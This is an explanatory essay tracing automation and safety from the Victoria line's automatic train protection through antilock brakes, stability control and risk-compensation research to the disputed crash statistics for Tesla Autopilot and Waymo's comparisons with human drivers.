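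Even if the driving system failed completely and missed the command to stop at a red signal, the emergency brakes would stop the train before it reached whatever the signal was protecting. The engineers had placed the command spot so that a train braking normally from full speed would halt at the signal. Partway there, the train should have slowed to 22 miles an hour, and from that point to the signal the rails carried the 180 code. A train still going at full speed would trigger the emergency brakes at that point. The empty track beyond it was long enough for the train to stop from full speed, with a margin of 30%.

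The benefit can be put as a simple product. If the driving system makes a dangerous error λ times an hour, and the protection system fails to catch a fraction q of such errors, accidents from this cause happen at a rate of

λ × q

per hour. With made-up numbers, a driving system that errs once in 1,000 hours, behind protection that misses one error in a million, would cause an accident once in a billion hours. Engineers can then concentrate their most demanding work on the protection, which has a much simpler job than driving.

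The equipment's later history fits this reasoning. *Victoria Line* (O'Flaherty, Jones and Glover, 2019) describes two boxes under the passenger seats, a "safety box" and an "autodriver". By the early 2000s engineers had replaced the autodriver twice with newer electronics, which they could do because safety did not depend on it. They kept the original safety box running because upgrading it would have taken considerable engineering effort.

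The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. On the Victoria line, both relied on track circuits, electrical circuits in the rails that detect trains. If a track circuit failed to detect a train, the driving system would get no command to stop and the safety system would permit full speed. Fail-safe design makes this very unlikely, but something similar happened on the Washington Metro in June 2009. A track circuit failed to detect a stationary train, and a train under automatic control hit it, killing nine people. The Metro then went back to manual driving.

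In normal service, the Victoria line's operator closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train drove itself to the next station. According to the enthusiast page *1967 tube stock*, the operator had no dead man's device to hold down. If the operator collapsed between stations, the train would stop at the next platform and stay there, where help could arrive more easily than in a tunnel. If the automatic equipment failed, the operator could drive by hand at up to 22 miles an hour, or 10 if the train was not receiving a code from the track.

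Some people argued for automatic driving as a safety feature. In February 1968 a member of parliament asked the transport minister what computer-driven trains could contribute to safety (Hansard, 1968). But Smith gave two other reasons for automatic driving, that it would keep staff to a minimum and that trains could run closer together. The signalling let an automatic train approach a platform while the previous train was still leaving, and the design allowed one train every 82 seconds. London Transport used protection, which was the safety feature, to run trains with fewer staff and at shorter intervals.

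### Grades of automation and the number of driverless lines

The railway industry ranks automation in five grades, abbreviated GoA. The Victoria line is at grade 2.

| Grade | Who drives | Staff on the train | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | A driver, by sight, without automatic protection | Driver | Street tram |
| GoA1 | A driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Many main-line trains |
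| GoA2 | The train, between stations | Operator who closes the doors, watches the track and can take over | Victoria line |
| GoA3 | The train | Attendant who works the doors and helps in emergencies | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA4 | The train | None needed | Riyadh metro |

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had a total of 2,279 km of metro lines at the highest grade of automation, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from the public transport association UITP. That was 11% of the world's metro track and 14% of its lines, or about 115 lines. Five years earlier, the total was 64 lines and 1,026 km, according to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). Since 2023, six more lines have opened in Riyadh, and the number in China is growing quickly. Totals depend on what counts as a metro. Another study that UITP worked on, summarised in Trackopedia's *Automated metro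 lines could double in length by 2030*, gives only 1,686 km for 2023.

Much less is known about how safe these lines are. UITP says they carry millions of passengers a day "safely and reliably", but it represents the industry and gives no accident rates. Decades of operation in dozens of cities suggest that driverless metros are not notably dangerous. It is harder to tell whether they are safer than metros with drivers, because driverless lines tend to be newer and often have platform doors, which prevent falls with or without a driver. Passengers on a stopped train may get out and walk along the track, which is a more serious problem without staff aboard. UITP published a paper on such "spontaneous evacuation" in 2025.

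### What else driverless trains needed

Automatic protection was close to essential for driverless trains, since without it any fault in the driving system could cause a collision. Yet the Victoria line has had both protection and automatic driving since 1968 and still has an operator on every train. London also did not need automatic driving to reduce crews, since by 1987 other Underground lines had changed to one-person operation with that person driving by hand. A minister told parliament that those lines had not omitted any of the Victoria line's safety measures, and that automatic driving was "not strictly a safety measure" (Hansard, 1987).

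A driver also watches for things that train protection does not detect, such as a person on the track or a coat caught in a door. Driverless metros deal with this mostly by keeping people away from the trains. They run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many have platform doors. Doing the same on a main line with level crossings and farmland on both sides would cost too much. Platform doors alone do not lead to driverless trains. When the Jubilee line extension opened in London in 1999, its underground stations had platform doors, and drivers learned to line up the train's doors with them by hand. Rail Engineer reports that automatic driving came later, because manual driving could not deliver the planned number of trains an hour.

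A new line can have all this from the start, which helps explain why so many driverless metros are in cities that built their metros recently. Converting an old line is much harder. *Research*, a study of conversions by the Community of Metros, a group of metro operators, covers platform doors, staffing and emergency procedures as well as trains and signals. The work also has to fit around daily service. During the Victoria line's modernisation, completed in 2012, old and new signalling ran side by side for years because London needed the line to stay open.

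Staff also have to agree to the change, or at least be unable to prevent it. In the United States, the Burlington's successor, BNSF, negotiated a tentative agreement in 2014 to run freight trains on part of its network with only an engineer in the cab and no conductor. The workers voted it down by five to one, according to *How RWU and the Workers On BNSF Saved the Two-Person Crew*, published by Railroad Workers United, which campaigned against the deal.

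## Antilock brakes, stability control and the first parts of automated driving

### How antilock brakes work

Antilock brakes ease the brakes for a driver who is pressing too hard, whereas automatic train protection applies them for a driver who has failed to. In an emergency many people stamp on the pedal, and on a slippery road the wheels may then lock, meaning they stop turning while the car slides on. A car with locked front wheels goes straight ahead however the driver steers, and one with locked rear wheels can spin.

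What matters is how much each wheel slips. Engineers define slip as

s = (v − ωr) / v

where v is the car's speed, ω is how fast the wheel is turning and r is the wheel's radius. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel has a slip of 1. On most hard roads a tyre grips best somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. An antilock system has a sensor at each wheel to measure its rotation, and a computer that estimates the car's speed from all four. When a wheel is about to lock, valves release the pressure in its brake, hold it and restore it, many times a second.

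The US regulator NHTSA tested antilock brakes in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. Its expert drivers made 494 hard stops in a straight line with the system on, and the vehicles never swung off line. With the system off, the vehicles swung off line in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports that the system typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet roads. On gravel it lengthened them by 28%, because it kept the wheels from locking and ploughing up a heap of stones that helps to stop the car.

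### How stability control works

Electronic stability control deals with skids that can start when nobody is braking. It compares how fast the car is turning with how fast the driver wants it to turn. In gentle driving the intended rate is roughly

v × δ / L

where δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. An electronic gyroscope, which does a similar job to the spinning wheels in Sperry's autopilot, measures the actual rate. If the tail slides out and the car turns too fast, the system brakes the outer front wheel, which pulls the nose back. If the car ploughs straight on, it brakes the inner rear wheel, which pulls the nose into the bend.

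To do this, the car must brake a wheel while the driver's foot is off the pedal. Antilock valves mostly regulate pressure that the driver has supplied, so stability control also needs a pump that builds pressure by itself. Traction control, which stops the driven wheels from spinning when the car accelerates, already used such a pump. With this equipment, a computer could apply the brakes when the driver had not.

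### From the brake pump to the traffic jam assistant

A series of later systems used the computer-controlled brake. The table lists them, with dates from *Three Decades of Driver Assistance Systems*, a history by German engineers (Bengler, Dietmayer and colleagues, 2014).

| System | Introduced | When the computer acts on the brakes | Main new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 1978 | A wheel is about to lock while the driver brakes | Wheel-speed sensors, valves |
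| Stability control | 1995 | The car is not turning as the driver steers | Gyroscope |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1999 | The car ahead is too close or too slow | Radar |
| Collision mitigation | 2003–2006 | A crash is about to happen and the driver has not reacted | None of importance |
| Traffic jam assistant | About 2013 | The traffic ahead slows or stops | Stereo camera, automatic steering |

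Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap of

d = v × T

where T is the time gap that the driver has chosen. At 30 metres a second with a two-second setting, the gap is 60 metres. The radar measures d, the wheel-speed sensors supply v, and the computer adjusts the engine and brakes until the two sides agree. So two parts that engineers had developed to prevent skids came to control a car's speed for hours at a time. In the traffic jam assistant the same kind of brakes works alongside automatic steering, and the driver only supervises.

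Lane keeping grew out of lane departure warning rather than from braking systems. It needs a camera to find the painted lines and acts mainly through the steering. In the 1990s, a research car crossed the United States with its steering 98% automated while people worked the pedals, which showed that automatic steering didn't depend on automatic brakes.

Adaptive cruise control used the brakes of an earlier safety feature, but carmakers sold it as a comfort feature, so the chain was not a simple progression from safety to autonomy either. In *From Adaptive Cruise Control to Active Safety Systems*, Sánchez, Seguer and colleagues (2001), who were testing a prototype from SEAT and Volkswagen, called the products then on sale comfort systems and proposed building emergency functions on top of them. Collision mitigation did this with the radar introduced for cruise control. It warns the driver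 with growing urgency, then brakes to reduce the severity of a crash it can no longer prevent. The European Union made it compulsory in new trucks from November 2013.

This is good evidence of reuse, but not that automated driving needed antilock brakes to come first. In 1995, the year stability control went on sale, a research car drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark at up to 175 km/h, with about 95% of the trip automated. A laboratory can make a car brake itself by fitting its own machinery to the pedal. The safety systems did more to lower the cost of automation than to make it possible. Once a car has the pump, valves and sensors, adaptive cruise control needs little more than a radar and software. The United States then required stability control in new cars from September 2011 and the European Union from November 2014, so even buyers with no interest in automation got computer-controlled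 brakes.

Manufacturers still decided how much to let these parts do. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Self-Driving Cars Will Sneak Onto Our Roads*, a reporter describes riding in a Ford in Madrid whose driver took his hands off the wheel without warning. The car steered itself back into its lane once, with a vibration and a light on the dashboard. When the driver still didn't take the wheel, the car warned him again but didn't steer. Ford feared that a driver whose car kept correcting itself would stop paying attention, and there was no technical reason for the limit.

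### Peltzman, Wilde and the target level of risk

The worry that drivers would become less careful was much older than lane keeping. In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks wrote that better brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer". They thought a driver would soon learn the shorter stopping distance and leave a correspondingly smaller margin.

The economist Sam Peltzman turned this into a general argument in 1975. He used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to examine the American standards of the 1960s, which required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other equipment. According to *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), he projected how many deaths there would have been without the standards and found that the actual number was no lower. He also found that the burden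 had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that there were more accidents that damaged only property.

Peltzman's explanation was that drivers trade safety against speed and excitement. They go faster until more speed no longer seems worth the danger. A padded dashboard makes extra speed less dangerous to the driver, so going somewhat faster becomes worthwhile, but the padding doesn't protect pedestrians from the faster car. We can predict from this that drivers will go faster, but not how much of the safety gain they will use up, which could be a tenth or all of it.

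The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people constantly compare the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept and, like a thermostat, adjust their behaviour until the two match. The theory implies that people compensate practically completely for safety measures in the long run. Only measures that change the target, such as rewards for driving without accidents, would have a lasting effect.

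Wilde's supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at once and returned to their old level within about a year. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people are careful while something is unfamiliar. Critics object that Wilde did not explain how to measure the target level of risk. Without an independent measure, one can treat any accident rate as the rate people were willing to accept.

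### Munich and Oslo taxis

Antilock brakes were a good test of these ideas because engineers expected so much of them. One German study predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl had a taxi company randomly assign drivers to otherwise identical cars with and without antilock brakes. Random assignment matters because careful people may be more likely to buy safety equipment, which would make it look more effective than it is.

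In accident records from 1981 to 1983, the taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers studied the drivers' behavior in 1985 and 1986, those with antilock brakes drove faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often got into situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

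The experiment is strong evidence that the drivers compensated, but weaker evidence that they cancelled the whole benefit. Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the crashes the brakes apparently caused were less severe than those they prevented, which suggests less harm overall. However, according to Vrolix, a later analysis of one year's accidents at the same company found no difference in severity.

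In Oslo, researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport and questioned their drivers on arrival. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, and those without by 2.8. At 80 km/h the difference is about 13 metres. In the American tests the brakes shortened stops on dry concrete by 5%, which at that speed is only a metre or two. If the brakes were the reason for the closer following, these drivers gave up much more following distance than they gained in shorter stops. But the study did not assign the cars at random, so the drivers may have differed to begin with. It found no difference in speed, perhaps because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own.

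### Drivers in Ohio and Washington State

Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and earn more by finishing trips sooner, so they may compensate more than other people. NHTSA's Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) studied ordinary motorists in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. They measured speeds with a laser from bridges over four Ohio highways, aiming at cars that had already passed so that drivers would not slow down. They also filmed the number plates to find out which cars had antilock brakes.

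Among 7,464 vehicles, those with antilock brakes averaged 69.9 miles an hour and the rest 69.5. The difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the site, the road surface and the age of the car. In a telephone survey from the same programme, many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had them, which may explain the lack of a significant difference.

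Mazzae and colleagues concluded that average drivers were not compensating for the brakes in real traffic. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, because they measured only speed, in daylight, on mostly straight divided highways with a 65 mph limit. The Oslo drivers had not driven faster either, but they had followed the car in front more closely, which the Ohio team did not measure.

A third study, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), followed the same people as they changed cars. It combined a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State with their accident records for 1992 to 1996, a period in which 270 of them switched to a car with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have antilock brakes, and the researchers tried to correct for this in their statistical model. Neither antilock brakes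 nor airbags had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

That inference is shaky, because the study didn't observe how anyone drove. Also, only 16 of its 646 accidents, before weighting, involved an evident injury or worse. The study estimated that airbags reduced the chance of such an injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. That result is compatible with no benefit, and also with the 40% reduction that the regulator's engineers had hoped for. The estimates for antilock brakes were similarly uncertain.

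In Purdue News' *Study* (2006), Fred Mannering, one of the researchers, gave a more persuasive example from his own driving. He owned a modern car and a 1969 MG sports car, and said he made "a special effort not to tailgate" in the MG because it lacked antilock brakes. Someone who switches between two such cars can feel the difference, but a person who has owned only modern cars may have nothing to compare them with.

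### What the crash records show

Crash records are a better guide to the total effect because they include whatever drivers did in response. Kahane and Dang used American data from 1995 to 2007 to compare cars with and without antilock brakes. They did this for each type of crash that braking might affect, using crashes that braking could not affect as a control. The table combines their results for passenger cars with the regulator's earlier estimates of the effect of stability control in cars that already had antilock brakes.

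| Change in passenger-car crashes | Antilock brakes | Adding stability control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% | −14% | −15% |
| Fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road | +9% | −36% | −30% |
| All crashes, fatal or not | −6% | −8% | −14% |

The last column comes from multiplying the effects. For fatal run-off-road crashes, 1.09 × 0.64 is about 0.70, a fall of 30%.

Antilock brakes thus prevented crashes but barely reduced the number of fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 13%, and fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads fell by 12%, but a rise in fatal crashes in which cars ran off the road cancelled these gains. In the early 1990s that rise had been 28%, which astonished engineers who had seen the brakes perform well on the test track.

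Risk compensation could explain the increase, since faster drivers leave the road more often. Some drivers may also not have known that the pedal shudders when the system works, and taken their foot off in alarm. Others may have jerked the steering wheel in fright, which does nothing when the front wheels are locked, but with antilock brakes the car turns and may leave the road. In NHTSA's experiments, drivers did steer too much in staged emergencies, but few left the road as a result. The increase shrank after a campaign taught people to keep pressing the pedal, which suggests that misuse was part of the problem. Kahane and Dang said they still had no convincing explanation for the rest.

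Antilock brakes shifted some harm to other people without anybody taking more risk, because a car that stops quickly is a hazard to a car behind it that can't. Evans found that on wet roads, antilock brakes made a car 32% (±8) less likely to hit the car ahead and 30% (±14) more likely to be hit from behind.

The results for stability control are much harder to reconcile with full compensation. In *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, Webb (2025) analysed American crashes from 2013 to 2015, about twenty years after the system went on sale, and found a 47.7% lower risk of single-vehicle crashes that began with a rollover. Her figure is adjusted for travel speed, which would hide some of the harm if stability control makes people drive faster, so the net benefit may be smaller. But the result agrees with earlier evaluations, and compensation would have to be very large to cancel it.

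Robert Crandall and John Graham also challenged Peltzman's original finding in 1984, when they repeated his analysis with data up to 1981. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. NHTSA estimates that its vehicle standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The agency is assessing its own rules, but even a small fraction of that number would contradict Wilde.

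### When compensation is strong and when it is weak

Vrolix reports two lists of conditions under which drivers compensate for a safety feature, one that Rune Elvik adapted from earlier work and one by James Hedlund. The lists largely agree. Drivers are more likely to compensate when they notice the feature, when it prevents crashes instead of making them less harmful, when they gain something by changing their behaviour, and when they are free to change it.

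These conditions help reconcile the studies of antilock brakes. Taxi drivers get to know the brakes and gain from hurrying, while many Ohio motorists hardly knew their cars had them. In a Canadian experiment on a closed course, drivers went faster with antilock brakes if they had practised hard braking first, but not significantly faster if they had only listened to an explanation. Standard brake tests could not have shown this. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the test drivers had to reach a set speed and then brake, so they could not adapt.

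Stability control gives drivers much less to respond to. It works mostly when a car is already starting to skid, and many owners may never feel it. An airbag does nothing until a crash, and the Oslo researchers found less compensation for airbags than for antilock brakes.

Adaptive cruise control meets all the conditions. Drivers feel it working throughout a trip, and it frees them to attend to something else. In a simulator study, people using it drove faster, and their smallest gap to the car ahead was shorter. The loss of attention matters more for autonomy, because a driver who stops watching the car ahead has left part of the job to the machine, while one who follows too closely because of antilock brakes is still driving. On a closed track, 18 drivers had to press the brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front. With adaptive cruise control on, they braked in time about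 a third less often. In another study, the system failed without warning, and 4 of the 12 drivers hit the car ahead.

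## Tesla Autopilot and Waymo: two routes to the driverless car

A car with partial automation can do most of the driving on a motorway by controlling its own speed and steering, but the driver must still watch the road at all times. In the early 2010s two Californian companies considered selling such cars. Google lent some to its employees, saw them stop paying attention, and decided to build only cars that need no driver. Tesla sold partial automation from 2015 under the name Autopilot and kept extending it, using data from customers' cars. By late 2026 both companies were running taxis with nobody at the wheel.

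### The 2014 sensors and Autosteer

In autumn 2014 Tesla began building every Model S with a forward radar, a forward camera, 12 ultrasonic sensors and brakes that a computer could control. In the announcement, which consultev's *Tesla* (2014) reproduces, Tesla said the package would "enable autopilot functionality" and promised software that would use it to avoid collisions. According to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model S gets AWD, Autopilot, and awesome acceleration* (2014), the magazine and others had long criticised the $90,000 car for lacking safety aids that were common in much cheaper ones.

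Tesla used the same sensors for safety and for automated driving, as NHTSA (2017) described after investigating a fatal crash. Automatic emergency braking acted only if both the radar and the camera detected a likely collision, and cruise control used the same two sensors to follow the car ahead. Autosteer, which Tesla added through a software update in October 2015, combined them with the ultrasonic sensors to keep the car in its lane. Tesla planned both uses from the start, so autonomy did not grow out of an older safety feature.

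Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while Autosteer was on, but added that over time this would no longer be necessary (Fortune, 2015). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the driver remained responsible, but also that in slow traffic the system worked "almost to the point where you can take your hands off the wheel", as Top Gear reported. He thought truly driverless cars were a few years away.

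The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and similar roads, but the software let people use it anywhere. Autosteer checked for a driver by measuring slight turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a warning, sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that, and began to slow the car after another 5 seconds. A car going 74 miles an hour travels about 0.6 miles in those 30 seconds.

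On 7 May 2016, a Model S driver near Williston, Florida, was using cruise control when a lorry crossed the highway ahead. He should have been able to see it for at least seven seconds, but neither he nor the car braked, and the crash killed him. NHTSA found no defect in the emergency braking. Engineers had designed it for rear-end collisions, its software recognised vehicles from images of their backs, and none of the manufacturers the agency surveyed had a system that braked for crossing traffic. Autosteer had made it easier for the driver to look away, but the emergency braking could not brake for him in this kind of crash.

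### From supervised driving to the robotaxi

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving and would eventually drive much more safely than people. The software was not ready, and for some months the first of these cars lacked even automatic emergency braking, a safety feature that older Teslas had.

Tesla used its customers' cars to develop the missing software. The cars had cameras even if their owners had not paid for the driving features, so Tesla could collect video of unusual situations and see where its software would have acted differently from the driver. In October 2020 selected customers began trying a version of Full Self-Driving that could handle city streets. Tesla later admitted more drivers based on a score for habits such as hard braking, and in late 2022 it opened the feature to every North American customer who had bought it.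 In 2024 it replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on video from its cars, and added "Supervised" to the product's name.

Throughout, the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla still asks drivers to pay full attention and keep their hands on the wheel when Autopilot is on, and says the current features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

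The driver's role changed with the robotaxi. In June 2025 Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee aboard to supervise. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that its taxis had covered 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. On 2 December the company announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that Tesla did not specify whether this included supervised driving. The fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in other states.

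Some of those vehicles are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began selling them to selected customers in November, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Waymo is still much larger. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's best week up to mid-October was 558,000 driverless miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring.

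Musk now says he is 99% confident that unsupervised driving will work everywhere on Earth in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). The forecast he made in 2015 came true in a few cities about a decade later.

### Did crashes fall by 40%?

The best-known evidence that Autopilot made driving safer comes from the report that closed the Williston investigation, in which NHTSA said that the cars' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". The agency compared crashes per mile before and after each car received Autosteer, counting only crashes in which an airbag inflated. It explained in a footnote that the later miles included all driving, with Autosteer on or off, so even an accurate figure would not have shown how safe the car was while steering itself.

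A Maryland research company asked for the data and had to sue to get them, 641 days later. It published its reanalysis as Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The agency's totals do produce its result:

before: 86 crashes / 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles

after: 192 crashes / 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

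That is a fall of 39%. But Tesla had often not reported a car's mileage at the time of installation, and the agency left out the unknown miles. The table shows how this affected different groups of cars. It omits 135 cars with other gaps in their records.

| Cars | Mileage reported at installation | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
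| 5,714 | Exact figure | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| 8,881 | One reading before and one after, with a gap between | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| 14,260 | Only a reading after | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| 14,791 | None | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

The bottom two rows include 18 crashes from before Autosteer but no miles for the same period, which makes the earlier crash rate too high. The gaps in the second row add up to roughly 58 million miles. The crash rate of these cars rose by about 60% if people drove all those miles before installation, but fell by more than three quarters if they drove them all afterwards.

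For the 5,714 cars with complete data, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. Quality Control Systems warned that even these data might be unreliable, because cars that had covered more miles implausibly appeared less likely to have had a crash. The data also leave out cars destroyed in crashes before they could receive Autosteer, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. The data therefore establish neither a 59% rise nor a 40% fall.

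By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Insurance Journal (2019), attributed it to an overworked agency doing a "back of the envelope calculation" that probably became more important than anyone had intended.

### Tesla's own figures and the insurers'

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures in 2018. In the first set, its cars had one crash for every 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on and one for every 1.92 million with it off, while the average for all American vehicles was one per 492,000. The national average is a poor comparison because it includes more young drivers and many older cars with less safety equipment.

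Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes some of these differences but leaves the type of road. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect at all, and that any driver has 0.25 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1 on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on motorways but only 30% of the rest, the rates are

with Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325

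without: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775

The transport researcher Noah Goodall tried to correct Tesla's crash figures for Autopilot. The crash rate with Autopilot had appeared to be 43% lower than without it. The difference shrank to about 10% when he allowed for road type, and when he also allowed for drivers' ages, the rate was about 11% higher with Autopilot. He had to estimate both adjustments from outside data, so his result is better evidence that Tesla's comparison was unsound than that Autopilot causes crashes.

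Insurers' claims records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the carmaker. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurers' research body, found 13% fewer claims for damage to the insured car in Teslas with Autopilot enabled, but no significant effect on claims for injuries or damage to other people's property. Its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), studied partial automation from Nissan and BMW in 2024 and found little evidence that it prevented crashes. The IIHS president, David Harkey, likened partial automation to power windows and heated seats.

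The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much better. When carmakers agreed in 2016 to make it standard, IIHS estimated that it would reduce rear-end crashes by 40%. Emergency braking also makes Autosteer's effect harder to judge, because some of the "before" miles in NHTSA's data were driven before Tesla switched on emergency braking. If crashes did fall, emergency braking may explain much of the drop.

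These disputes affect how much autonomy regulators allow. In a letter to NHTSA about Tesla's statistics for Full Self-Driving, Senator Markey's office argued that misleading figures could encourage drivers to rely on the system too much. The office added that the push to allow more autonomous vehicles depends heavily on safety claims.

### The 2023 recall and the Florida verdict

In 2017, NHTSA concluded that Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse Autopilot and had dealt with any unreasonable risk. It was less satisfied after a second investigation, which looked at how Autopilot might weaken NHTSA's main safeguard, "the driver's supervision". By the time it closed that investigation in April 2024, the agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

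In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autosteer's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added more checks on the driver. Crashes continued among updated cars, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo and the driver responsible for the rest. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it while his Model S was on Autopilot. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million,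 and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The recall and the verdict are useful mainly as evidence of how crashes involving Autopilot happen. In both Williston and Key Largo, the driver stopped watching and the car did not brake for the hazard. Neither the recall nor the verdict establishes whether Autopilot increases crashes overall, because neither depended on how often the same people would have crashed without it.

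### Why Google gave up driver assistance

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. A few years later it was testing a hands-free feature for highway driving, also called AutoPilot, which it saw as a quick way to get a product on the market. Chris Urmson, the project's director, said that 140 employees tried the cars, according to Fortune (2016). One of them, who owned a Porsche, had considered the project "stupid", but after some time in the car he didn't want to give it back.

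The testers had to keep their eyes on the road. Business Insider reports that Google had told them it would take the feature away if cameras in the cars showed them looking away. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Arab News, 2017) reports that the cameras recorded people using their phones, putting on makeup and napping at up to 56 miles an hour. Google abandoned the feature in 2013. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, told reporters that people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness" (AutoTrader.ca, 2017).

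The testers behaved like this even though they knew about the cameras. But how often they looked away, and how that compared with ordinary driving, when people also use their phones, can't be determined from the video clips Waymo showed journalists. Other companies responded differently to the same problem, by looking for better ways to monitor drivers.

Waymo also relied on human supervision for years, paying trained staff to sit behind the wheel and watch the road. Its cars took about ten years to drive their first 10 million miles and only one year to drive the next 10 million. In 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Waymo's *10 Innovations That Make Driving Safer, and What Comes Next* lists safety technologies such as seat belts and antilock brakes, with driver assistance, which Waymo itself never sold, in ninth place and fully autonomous cars in tenth.

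### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction is

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 0.82

or 82%, regardless of who was at fault. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less common.

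The two kinds of record are hard to compare because Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while people often don't report theirs to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes a method that uses police records for the same places and types of road and vehicle. On its website, Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% rarer, and that comparison doesn't adjust for unreported crashes.

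The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or tired and people in old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day. Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough for the comparison to show much about deaths. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

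An independent study from IIHS also found a large benefit. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The rate of these crashes was 68% lower than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40% less likely to be hit from behind. Antilock brakes, by contrast, had made cars less likely to run into the vehicle ahead on wet roads but more likely to be hit from behind.

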